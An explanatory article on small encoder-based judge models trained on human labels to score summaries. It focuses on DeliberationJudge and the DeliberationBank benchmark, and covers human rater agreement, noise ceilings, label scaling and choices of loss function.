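# Small judge models trained on human labels to score summaries at benchmark scale

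## What is a small trained judge, and why is one wanted?

A small trained judge is a compact language model that researchers have trained on human quality scores so that it can score new texts on its own. Such judges are used in benchmarks, which set many systems the same task and compare the results. When the task is writing, a person or a model has to grade the outputs. In summarization, a summarizer, usually a large language model, condenses a long document or many short ones, and the judge gives the summary numerical scores. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, describe one such judge, DeliberationJudge, which scores summaries of what members of the public wrote about tipping, tariffs, health insurance and other contested issues.

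### Why summaries are hard to score

A summary has no answer key, because what is worth keeping from a text depends on who is reading and why. For *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) had people summarize 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, and highlight the sentences they relied on. On average, 5.4 sentences per article were highlighted by at least one of five annotators, 0.6 by three or more, and only 0.028 by all five, or about three sentences across all 100 articles. When the researchers supplied three questions for each summary to answer, the number highlighted by three or more annotators rose to 1.4 per article, so part of the disagreement came from the vagueness of the task.

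People can still grade summaries usefully if told what to look for. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) shows the current practice. Annotators saw six summaries of each source, one by a person and five by large language models, without knowing which was which. They rated each from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. A single overall score would have hidden this trade-off, which is a good reason to want several scores from a judge, whether human or model.

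Human evaluation also takes a lot of work. With three annotators, six summaries and four dimensions, the protocol of Liu and colleagues requires 72 ratings for every source text before any ranking. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, still call human evaluation the gold standard for generated text, but also describe it as expensive, slow and hard to keep up while a model is under development. The traditional cheap substitute, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference, so it doesn't count synonyms as matches. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, report that its correlation with human judgement is near zero when the summarizers being compared have similar scores, as they commonly do.

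### Prompted judges and trained judges

Most evaluators now use a prompted judge, which is a large general-purpose model instructed in words to grade a text. The judge takes in the text, the instructions and sometimes a reference answer, and it writes a score or a verdict, often with an explanation. It has not been trained for the particular task. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, describe such judges as the default for open-ended output. Prompted judges are attractive because an evaluator can change what they grade by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

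The drawback of that flexibility is that the grade depends on how the instructions are worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took grading instructions from established evaluation methods and had the language model Claude 3 Opus reword each one four times without changing its meaning, producing five versions of each. One version might ask "Is the response understandable?" and another whether the response is clear and easy to comprehend. Human reviewers confirmed that the versions set the same task. The researchers then measured how consistently each model graded the same items under different versions, using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa reached 0.89 when a single prompt was run repeatedly, but averaged 0.40 across the rewordings. Ten human annotators who worked from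 the same rewordings reached 0.80, so the instructions were clear enough for people to apply fairly consistently.

The problem looks particularly bad for summaries. Subasic and colleagues also compared the grades of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.1, on identical tasks. The two models agreed closely on objective tasks (kappa 0.82) but hardly at all on summarization (0.25). The choice of model and the wording therefore both matter when summaries are graded this way.

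A trained judge needs no instructions. It takes in only the summary and whatever the summary should reflect, and it outputs scores directly, with no written reply to parse. Its standard of quality comes from the labels used in training. If people gave high marks to summaries that covered many viewpoints, the trained model will tend to score such summaries highly. OmniScore, a family of judges built by Alam and colleagues, works this way. Each model has fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and returns four scores, for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. The same design also suits narrower jobs. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small model that decides whether an answer is correct, which is a question of fact rather than preference.

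A trained judge of this type returns the same score every time it is given the same text. This makes results reproducible, though the scores can still be wrong. Its criteria are fixed by training, so users can't instruct it to weigh brevity more heavily or to check for a political slant that its training labels never covered. Adding a criterion requires new labels and retraining. The judge also outputs scores without explanations, so users can't tell from the output what caused a surprising score. Alam and colleagues therefore present OmniScore as a complement to prompted judges, mainly for large-scale benchmarking and offline analysis.

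### Encoders and fine-tuning

The small model inside a trained judge is often an encoder, a term that *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains for non-specialists. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents some of its meaning. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every vector using the others. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a deposit, but ends with a different vector in each. An encoder can use the tokens both before and after each token to adjust its vector, and it outputs the finished vectors rather than text. The models behind chatbots are decoders, which use only the tokens that came before to predict the next one, repeating this until the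 reply is complete.

A judge has to read text but not write it, which suggests using an encoder, and there is decent evidence for that choice. Comparisons of encoders and decoders had long been hard to interpret because the models differed in size and training data. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of the two, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe. The encoders were better at classification and at retrieving relevant documents, while the decoders were better at generating text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion, even after the researchers gave the decoder extra encoder-style training. None of these tests involved scoring quality, so the results show only that an encoder is a sensible starting point for a judge.

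DeliberationJudge starts from DeBERTaV3-base, a version of the DeBERTa encoder that is tiny by current standards. *Vocabulary-level Memory Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) puts it at 184.4 million parameters, of which 98.4 million store the starting vectors for its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, leaving 86 million for everything else. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the summarizers that DeliberationJudge scores, has 671 billion parameters, more than 3,600 times as many as the whole encoder.

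An encoder of this kind is trained in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no human labels because the training task is made from the text itself. For instance, the model may learn to predict hidden words from the words on either side. According to *DeBERTaV3* (2021), this encoder was pre-trained on 160 gigabytes of text. The result is a general-purpose language model that has not yet been trained on people's judgments of summaries.

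Fine-tuning, the second stage, uses the human scores. Researchers attach a regression head, a few small layers that turn the encoder's vector into numerical scores, and run labelled examples through the combined model. At each step the training program compares the predicted scores with the human ones and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. The labelled set can be small because most of the learning has already happened in pre-training, and Zhu and colleagues used 3,600 annotated examples.

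### Measuring agreement by rank

To find out whether the fitted judge is any good, researchers compare its scores with human scores on examples that it did not meet in training. The usual yardstick is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which compares two orderings and ignores the scales behind them. That is convenient here, since people score from 1 to 5 and DeliberationJudge from 0 to 1. Take five invented summaries:

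| Summary | People's score | Judge's score | People's rank | Judge's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4.1 | 0.74 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2.9 | 0.52 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 2.0 | 0.55 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of summaries and S is the sum of the last column. Here n is 5 and S is 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give something near 0. The judge in the table made two small mistakes, each a swap of neighbours, and each cost 0.1. Had it left B, C and D alone but exchanged the best summary with the worst, ρ would have dropped to −0.6. (Ties are common when people choose whole numbers from 1 to 5. Tied items then share the average of their ranks, and the calculation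 uses the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.)

With only five items, ρ can change only in steps of 0.1, so a single swapped pair makes a visible difference. Because ρ depends only on order, it doesn't show whether a judge is uniformly too generous. If the judge had added 0.2 to all five scores, ρ would still be 0.8.

### DeliberationBank and its 696,600 scores

DeliberationJudge was built for DeliberationBank, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues designed around public consultations. Citizens' assemblies and similar exercises can gather hundreds or thousands of free-form comments, which somebody has to summarize for the officials who will act on them. A language model can write a summary in seconds, but it is harder to establish whether that summary is fair to the people who commented. DeliberationBank tries to measure this fairness.

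It has ten questions. Five are open-ended, such as how AI has changed the respondent's life or how tipping should work. The other five ask for a position on a policy, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone or accept more refugees. The researchers recruited 3,000 people in the United States, 300 per question, and each wrote an opinion on one question. They then had 18 summarizers condense these opinions. The summarizers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and ranged from the frontier models of mid-2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

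The judge scores each summary on four dimensions. Representativeness is how well the summary captures a given person's opinion. Informativeness is how much varied, detailed and non-repetitive information it conveys. Neutrality is how balanced and free of slanted language it is, and policy approval is how suitable it seems for decision-makers to use. The judge was trained on scores from a separate group of people, each of whom wrote an opinion on the question before grading a summary of other people's opinions.

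DeliberationJudge is unusual in that it scores a summary separately against each opinion the summarizer received. It takes in the question, one person's opinion and the summary, and returns four numbers between 0 and 1, so a summary of 300 opinions gets 300 sets of scores. A summary of views on tariffs, for example, may serve most contributors well but leave out a few of them altogether. Separate scores let the researchers check whose opinions are missing, which a single grade for the whole summary would hide.

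It also makes the number of scores balloon. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how summarizers cope with more input, so they gave each one subsets of 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90, 120, 160, 200, 240 and 300 opinions per question, and had it summarize each subset three times. The total number of scorings does not appear in their paper, but it follows from the published design, assuming one subset of each size per question. The eleven sizes add up to 1,290 opinions. Multiply by 3 runs, 10 questions and 18 summarizers:

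1,290 × 3 × 10 × 18 = 696,600

Each of those scorings produces four numbers, for a total of nearly 2.8 million across the benchmark. This total excludes side experiments in which the summarizers condensed 1,000 opinions at a time.

There are only 5,940 summaries (11 × 3 × 10 × 18). People could grade each one once, and the researchers did collect 4,500 human annotations. But scoring each summary against every opinion multiplies the work by an average of 117, which is too much for people to do. Each summarizer added to the comparison later requires another 38,700 scorings.

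Zhu and colleagues require a judge for this job to be reliable and efficient. Reliability means that its scores follow human preferences, and here they build on work by Michiel Bakker and others, who trained a model to predict whether individuals would approve of a proposed consensus statement. To be efficient, the judge must be light enough to run at this volume without prohibitive cost. Careful human raters can be reliable, and word-overlap scores are easily efficient enough. The case for a small trained judge depends on it meeting both requirements with only a few thousand human labels to learn from.

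## How far do people agree when they judge summaries?

A trained judge learns how to score summaries from human labels, which depend partly on who gave them. Two people who grade the same summary often give it different scores, even if both are experts working from the same instructions. This disagreement adds noise to the judge's training data and limits how closely its scores can match human scores in tests.

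### Ratings and comparisons

A rating label is one person's score for one summary, usually from 1 to 5. A comparison label records which of two summaries a person thinks is better, and sometimes how much better, such as "slightly better".

Ratings show how good a summary is in absolute terms, and they let researchers compare summaries that nobody has read side by side. Their weakness is that people use the scale differently. One rater starts at 5 and takes off a point for each fault. Another keeps 5 for a summary that could hardly be improved, so a 4 from this rater is higher praise. A simple model of a rating is

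rating = q + s + e

where q is the quality of the summary, s is how generous the rater tends to be, and e is a passing error, such as a lapse of attention. If a different person rates each summary, s varies from label to label and looks just like a difference in quality.

In a comparison, the same person judges both summaries, so their generosity cancels out:

(q₁ + s + e₁) − (q₂ + s + e₂) = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

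Preference labels don't record how good either summary is, so a narrow preference between two terrible summaries produces the same label as one between two excellent ones.

When people comparing two summaries also rate their confidence, some of the differences in how each person uses a scale return. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, and had to calculate a confidence threshold for each person to pick out the dependable labels. For a separate set of ratings, they tried to standardize the scale by describing scores 1, 4 and 7 in writing and limiting accuracy to 5 out of 7 for any summary with an unsupported statement, however small.

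### SummEval: experts and crowd workers

*SummEval* (2020) describes human ratings of 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems produced from 100 news articles. Researchers were still reanalysing these ratings in 2026. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts who had written about summarization rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, consistency is whether the facts match the article, fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is whether the summary picks out what is important.

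SummEval measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is interpreted like Fleiss' kappa, and a negative value means that raters differ more than chance would predict. Alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then rechecked scores that differed by more than two points, this time seeing one another's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of the rise must come from correcting mistakes, but the researchers acknowledge that the second round may also have pulled scores towards the first-round average. The 0.41 is therefore the better guide to how far experts agree when they work independently.

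The two groups also differed from each other. When the researchers averaged each group's scores for every summary, the correlation between experts and crowd was close to zero. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, broke the comparison down by criterion, using the median score of each group:

| Criterion | Alpha, one expert against the median of the other two (mean) | Alpha, crowd median against expert median |
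|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The experts and the crowd disagreed most on fluency. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, whereas the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. Alpha counts a consistent gap between two groups' scores as disagreement, so the value of −0.39 doesn't mean that crowd workers preferred less fluent summaries. Haldar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model Gemma 3, which had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts on fluency even though its ranking of the summaries correlated weakly but positively with theirs. But such a gap can't fully explain the crowd's disagreement with the experts, because a constant gap doesn't affect correlation, and the correlation in the original study was also near zero.

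The crowd workers also barely distinguished the criteria. Haldar and colleagues calculated alpha between each pair of criteria within a group, and it averaged 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. A crowd worker who liked a summary tended to score it higher on every criterion. This may be why the crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first, but hardly agreed with the experts. High agreement shows that raters are applying a similar standard, which may not be the one in the instructions.

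### Trained raters still disagree

Better training is an obvious way to reduce disagreement, and Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. This dataset is known as TL;DR, after its source data. The labelers practised on shared examples with feedback and could ask questions in a chat room, and the worst performers lost the job. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post, which helped expose ambiguous wording.

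Two labelers picked the same summary only 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed, because the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a subset of the data. When the researchers discussed the cases, their agreement rose to about 95%.

In one of their examples, the writer of a post was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her worries but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed, while the other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The choice depends on how much accuracy a reader will trade for coverage, so more careful reading would not settle the disagreement.

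*SEAHORSE* (2023) takes a different approach, replacing scales with questions that raters answer with yes, no or unsure. Full-time raters, who had first practised on summaries with known answers, judged 96,645 summaries in six languages. Most summaries had one rater, but the researchers collected extra ratings for a subset to measure agreement:

| Question about the summary | Pairs of raters who agreed | Alpha |
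|---|---|---|
| Can the rater understand it? | 93% | 0.49 |
| Is it free of needless repetition? | 97% | 0.87 |
| Is it grammatical? | 89% | 0.35 |
| Does the article support everything in it? | 73% | 0.47 |
| Does it capture the main ideas? | 68% | 0.40 |
| Is it a concise account of the article? | 72% | 0.41 |

Grammar has the lowest alpha despite 89% agreement because most summaries were grammatical. If nine in ten were, two people who each said yes at random 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and 89% is only modestly higher. Raw agreement can therefore make labels look more reliable than they are. The question about main ideas had the lowest raw agreement, which fits Kryściński and colleagues' finding that people seldom highlight the same sentences as important.

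Newer collections suggest that narrower questions can help annotators agree. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.58 for checking facts and 0.79 for matching a summary against a list of key facts, in English and Chinese. But the annotators had help from a system of language models, which may have made their answers more similar. Narrow tasks can also produce low agreement. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked the errors in the same summaries. Their overlap was only 0.34 for longer summaries and 0.28 for shorter ones, where 1 means that both groups marked the same passages.

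Alam and colleagues built a human-labelled test set for OmniScore that includes 2,037 summaries in four languages, each rated by two annotators. They report agreement of 0.78 overall and 0.68 on clarity, but these figures are not comparable with alpha. They measure the spread of the ratings against the largest spread possible, so two annotators who always differed by one point on a five-point scale would still score about 0.9.

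### How people labelled DeliberationBank

Zhu and colleagues collected both kinds of label for DeliberationBank. They took 750 summaries, 75 for each of the ten questions, from five of the summarizers: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. Six people graded each summary, which required 4,500 annotators, each working on only one question.

Every annotator first wrote their own opinion on the question, then read a summary of other people's opinions and rated it from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) on the benchmark's four dimensions. They judged representativeness by how far the summary reflected their own perspective, and policy approval by whether they personally would want policymakers to use it.

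Finally, the annotators compared the summary with another on the same question, using a five-point scale for each dimension. The researchers arranged each question's summaries randomly in a ring and paired each one with those that came after it, so every summary appeared in about the same number of comparisons. Each annotator gave eight scores, and together they gave 36,000. The researchers discarded responses from people who finished implausibly fast.

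Six people graded each summary, but only one person labelled each instance, which combines an opinion with the summaries judged from its point of view. Suppose a supporter of tariffs gives a summary 2 for representativeness and an opponent gives it 5. The supporter may have misread the summary, which would be noise, or the summary may neglect the case for tariffs, which is what the benchmark is meant to detect. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

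The problem is greatest for representativeness, on which annotators are supposed to differ. Informativeness and neutrality depend more on the summary itself, though people on opposite sides of an issue may also disagree about what counts as balanced.

Researchers could separate rating errors from real differences of opinion by asking the same people to rate the same summaries again some weeks later, or by asking a second person to read an annotator's opinion and score the summary on the annotator's behalf. Zhu and colleagues report neither test and give no figure for agreement among the annotators.

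### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with noisy labels. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. This limit follows from measurement theory, which *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies to automatic scores for summaries.

Write the human label as X = T + E, where T is the part that would recur if people labelled the item again and E is random error. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from T, or Var(T)/Var(X). In the same way, write the judge's score as Y = U + F, with reliability Var(U)/Var(Y). If the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else, they add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

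corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) × √[Var(T)/Var(X) × Var(U)/Var(Y)]

or, in words,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(label reliability × judge reliability)

The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the square root is the ceiling.

DeliberationJudge always gives the same summary the same score, so its reliability in this sense is 1. If the reliability of the labels is 0.35, the ceiling on its correlation with them is √0.35, or 0.59. Zhu and colleagues report an overall correlation of about 0.48 with human labels, which would be 81% of that ceiling. A prompted judge can give the same summary different scores on different runs, a problem that *Rating Roulette* (2025) examines. If its reliability were 0.8, its ceiling would be √(0.35 × 0.8), or 0.53.

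The 0.35 is an assumption, because Zhu and colleagues do not report a ceiling or the reliability needed to calculate one. The conclusion depends heavily on it:

| Assumed label reliability | Ceiling | 0.48 as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 96% |
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 81% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 68% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 57% |

On the first row, the judge has almost nothing left to gain. On the last, it misses a great deal that the labels could have taught it. Reliability can't be much below 0.23, since the ceiling would then be lower than the correlation observed. (The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for the rank correlation used here.)

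It is also unclear which measure of reliability to use. Agreement among the six people who graded a summary would be too pessimistic, because it counts differences of viewpoint as noise, and DeliberationJudge can predict some of those differences from the opinion it receives. Asking the same person twice would be too optimistic, because a generous rater is likely to be generous both times. That generosity would count as part of T, even though the judge receives no information about it. The right value lies between the two.

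### One label each, or several?

With a budget for 4,500 labels, researchers could label 4,500 items once or 1,500 items three times. Averaging k labels per item divides the error variance by k, which raises reliability from R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). If a single label has a reliability of 0.35, averaging three raises reliability to 0.62 and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with the labels from 0.59 to 0.79.

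Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers made mistakes too, so accuracy may have improved by more than these five points. Suppose one summary in each pair is better and each person independently picks it 83% of the time. Two people would then agree 72% of the time. The majority of three would be right 92% of the time but would agree with a fourth person only 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. In this simple model, using three labels instead of one cuts the error rate from 17% to 8%.

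Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless collected only one label for most comparisons so that they could cover more of them. This makes sense for training, where a model learns from many similar examples and random errors partly cancel out. They also found that removing low-confidence labels made the trained judge less accurate, and that leaving out the weaker labelers didn't help.

Zhu and colleagues defend using one label per item by citing two older studies, but these offer mixed support. Snow and colleagues, in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), found that models trained on non-expert labels could match those trained on expert labels, but also that it took about four non-experts per item to match one expert at judging emotion in headlines. Sheng and colleagues, in *Get Another Label?* (2008), concluded that repeated labelling can be better when labels are noisy.

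Extra labels reduce only random error. SummEval had five crowd workers score each summary, but their combined scores still had almost no relation to the experts' scores because the crowd applied a different standard. More workers of the same kind would only have measured the crowd's standard more precisely.

A sensible compromise is to label most items once and a smaller set several times. SEAHORSE does this, and Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. This gives wide coverage for training and enough repeated labels to estimate the ceiling set by human disagreement. DeliberationBank has no repeated labels, so only one person judged each of the 900 instances that Zhu and colleagues held back for testing.

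## How is the judge built and trained?

Zhu and colleagues trained DeliberationJudge with an ordinary regression loss, and its design draws on several earlier judges.

### Earlier trained judges

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model could learn to score summaries from a small set of human ratings, without needing a human-written reference. Five crowd workers had rated each of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, a judge whose scores guide the training or selection of another model's outputs. BERT, an older encoder, turned the article and the summary into two vectors, and a small network turned these into a score. Because they had so little data, the researchers kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only the small network. The reward model's scores had a Spearman correlation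 of 0.505 with human ratings, compared with 0.290 for a common version of ROUGE.

Stiennon and colleagues started from decoders that could already summarize Reddit posts and added one layer that output a single number. They trained both the language model and the new layer on comparisons instead of ratings. To test the effects of data and model size, they trained seven models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the training data raised the share of human choices that the judge predicted correctly by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. These figures come from GPT-3-era models, so they are a poor guide to the gains available now.

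Both of these judges gave a summary the same score for every reader. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, made the score depend on the reader. Small groups of people in the UK wrote opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted statements that the group might endorse. A reward model with 70 billion parameters took the question, one participant's opinion and a draft, and predicted how strongly that participant would agree with the draft. The system combined these predictions across the group to choose the best of 16 drafts. DeliberationJudge takes the same three inputs, with a summary in place of the draft.

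Bakker and colleagues also filtered their labels strictly. Participants rated every draft twice on a seven-point scale, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone whose two sets matched poorly, which removed about a third of the people in the training data. They then turned the remaining ratings into pairs and dropped every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less, which left 10,434 pairs. Training was faster and the judge was more accurate without these near-ties.

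The *SEAHORSE* judges added a separate score for each quality. For each of six yes-or-no questions, the researchers trained a copy of mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, to read an article and its summary and output "0" or "1". The judges' correlations with human answers ranged from 0.45 for grammar to 0.86 for repetition, while ROUGE's never exceeded 0.13. Getting all six scores requires running six large models, whereas DeliberationJudge produces its four scores in a single pass through a small model.

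### From text to four scores

DeliberationJudge takes its three inputs as one text, with a short label before each part and a special token between parts. The text can be up to 4,096 tokens long. BERT accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so Böhm and colleagues had to split longer articles into overlapping windows.

Joining the texts lets the encoder compare them. In DeBERTa's layers, words in the opinion can change the vectors for words in the summary. If the opinion complains that tipping lets employers underpay their staff, the vectors for a summary sentence about wages can reflect whether the summary makes the same complaint. In Böhm and colleagues' judge, BERT processed the article and the summary separately, so only the small network on top could compare them. The disadvantage of joining the texts is that the encoder must run again for every opinion, even when the summary stays the same.

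DeBERTaV3's pre-training is reasonable preparation for this close reading. A smaller model replaces some words in a passage with plausible alternatives, and the encoder learns to detect the replacements. According to *DeBERTaV3*, switching to this task from predicting hidden words raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The scores come from a single vector. Every input begins with a classification token, usually called CLS, which doesn't stand for any word. During fine-tuning, the model learns to gather whatever is useful for scoring into the final vector of this token, which has 768 numbers. A hidden layer reduces the 768 numbers to 384, and a last layer turns those into four, one for each dimension of quality. Finally, a sigmoid function squeezes each of the four into the range from 0 to 1:

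score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An output z of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, an output of 1 becomes 0.73 and an output of −2 becomes 0.12.

The added layers have about 297,000 weights, less than 0.2% of the model. These weights start with random values, and fine-tuning adjusts them together with the encoder's.

Zhu and colleagues trained the model on 3,600 instances for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. They updated the weights after every 16 examples, or 6,750 times in total if each instance supplies one example. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose to 0.00004 over the first 15% of training and then declined. To discourage memorization, they also switched off a random tenth of the values in the added layers at each step, a technique called dropout.

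Thirty epochs is a lot compared with earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models for one epoch, and Bakker and colleagues stopped after 0.8 epochs because their model was starting to overfit, fitting the training data more closely at the expense of new cases. Those models were much larger than DeBERTa, and each statement in Bakker and colleagues' data appeared in many pairs, so the right number of epochs for DeBERTa could well be higher. Researchers normally find that number by tracking performance on a validation set, which is data used for neither training nor the final test, but Zhu and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set.

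### Putting ratings and comparisons on one scale

DeliberationJudge learns from ratings and comparisons as if they were the same kind of label. Ratings keep their values from 1 to 5, while comparisons get values on a wider range, from −1 to 7. A formula then converts every raw label into a training target between 0 and 1:

y = (raw + 1) / 8

Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. A summary that deserves a perfect rating should therefore score 0.75, which affects how the benchmark's results should be read. The average scores of the 18 summarizers run from 0.550 to 0.622. These look like mediocre marks out of 1, but converted back to the rating scale they are about 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5. (The conversion is approximate, because the comparison labels also influenced the scores.)

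Zhu and colleagues call the mapping of comparisons linear but don't spell it out. One possible explanation fits the odd published range of −1 to 7. An annotator may rate the first summary from 1 to 5, then say how much better or worse the second one is, from −2 for much worse to +2 for much better. Adding this offset to the first summary's rating would give an estimated rating for the second, with a minimum of 1 − 2 = −1 and a maximum of 5 + 2 = 7. For example, if the first summary gets a 4 and the second is slightly better, the second gets a 5, or 0.75 after scaling.

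This explanation also fits the test set, where the researchers split each two-summary item into two single-summary examples. It is still an inference, because a linear mapping could also mean stretching the five possible answers to −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of the rating.

Either method loses information, because the judge sees one summary at a time but some of its labels came from people who were comparing two. If the label is a rating plus an offset, and a rating is again quality q plus generosity s plus error e, the second summary's label is

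(q₁ + s + e₁) + (q₂ − q₁ + e₂) = q₂ + s + e₁ + e₂

where e₂ is the error in the comparison. The rater's generosity, which a comparison would normally cancel out, returns here along with the error from the first rating. The method also assumes that "slightly better" is worth exactly one point on the rating scale.

Stretching the answers would be worse, because a mediocre summary would get a high label when paired with a terrible one and a low label when paired with an excellent one. The judge sees only one summary, so it could not distinguish these cases. If the pairs were random and the annotators never made mistakes, half the variance in the comparison labels would still come from the unseen summary. Even a perfect judge of single summaries could therefore not reach a correlation with those labels above √0.5, or 0.71.

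### The loss function

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. DeliberationJudge uses the Huber loss, which treats small and large errors differently. If the error is e and the threshold is δ, the loss is

- ½e² when |e| is at most δ
- δ(|e| − ½δ) when |e| is greater than δ

If an annotator rates a summary 4 for neutrality, the target is 0.625. If the judge predicts 0.50, the error is 0.125 and the loss is ½ × 0.125² = 0.0078. The training program averages this loss with those for the other three dimensions.

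The second branch is meant to limit the influence of outliers, such as a rating from someone who misread the scale. Squared error grows quickly, so a few bad labels can have a large effect on the model. Zhu and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the Huber loss, but they set the threshold at 1.0. The targets and predictions all lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1 and the second branch never applies. Their loss is therefore half the squared error, with no extra protection against outliers.

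A lower Huber threshold of 0.125, equal to one point on the rating scale, would have reduced the influence of large errors. Suppose an annotator gives a summary a 1 and the judge predicts 0.75, the equivalent of a 5. The error is 0.5. Half the squared error is 0.125, while the Huber loss with the lower threshold is 0.055, and its gradient with respect to the prediction is only a quarter as large.

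Squared error also pulls predictions towards the average. If two people with near-identical opinions rate the same summary 2 and 5, the loss is lowest when the judge predicts 3.5 for both. The judge's scores will be less spread out than the human ratings, especially where people disagree a lot. This doesn't matter for a rank correlation, but it makes very high or very low scores unlikely, even for summaries that some readers loved or hated.

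### Learning directly from comparisons

Another weakness of scoring each summary against its own target is that the loss ignores the order of the summaries. Suppose the targets for summaries A and B are 0.625 and 0.75, so B is better. One judge predicts 0.55 for A and 0.675 for B. Another predicts 0.70 for A and 0.675 for B. Every prediction is off by 0.075, so the two judges have the same loss, although only the first ranks the summaries correctly.

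The Bradley-Terry loss, which Stiennon and colleagues used, deals with order directly. During training, the judge scores both summaries in a pair separately, and the loss is

−log sigmoid(score of the preferred summary − score of the other)

The sigmoid turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer the first summary. The loss is small when the judge gives a high probability to the choice the person made:

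| Preferred score minus other score | Predicted probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted them after training to make human-written summaries average 0. DeliberationBank's comparisons would also fail to put summaries about tariffs and summaries about tipping on a common scale, because each comparison is between summaries for the same question.

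The output layer would also have to change, because a Bradley-Terry judge needs unbounded scores. DeliberationJudge's scores lie between 0 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 1, and the predicted probability could not exceed about 0.73.

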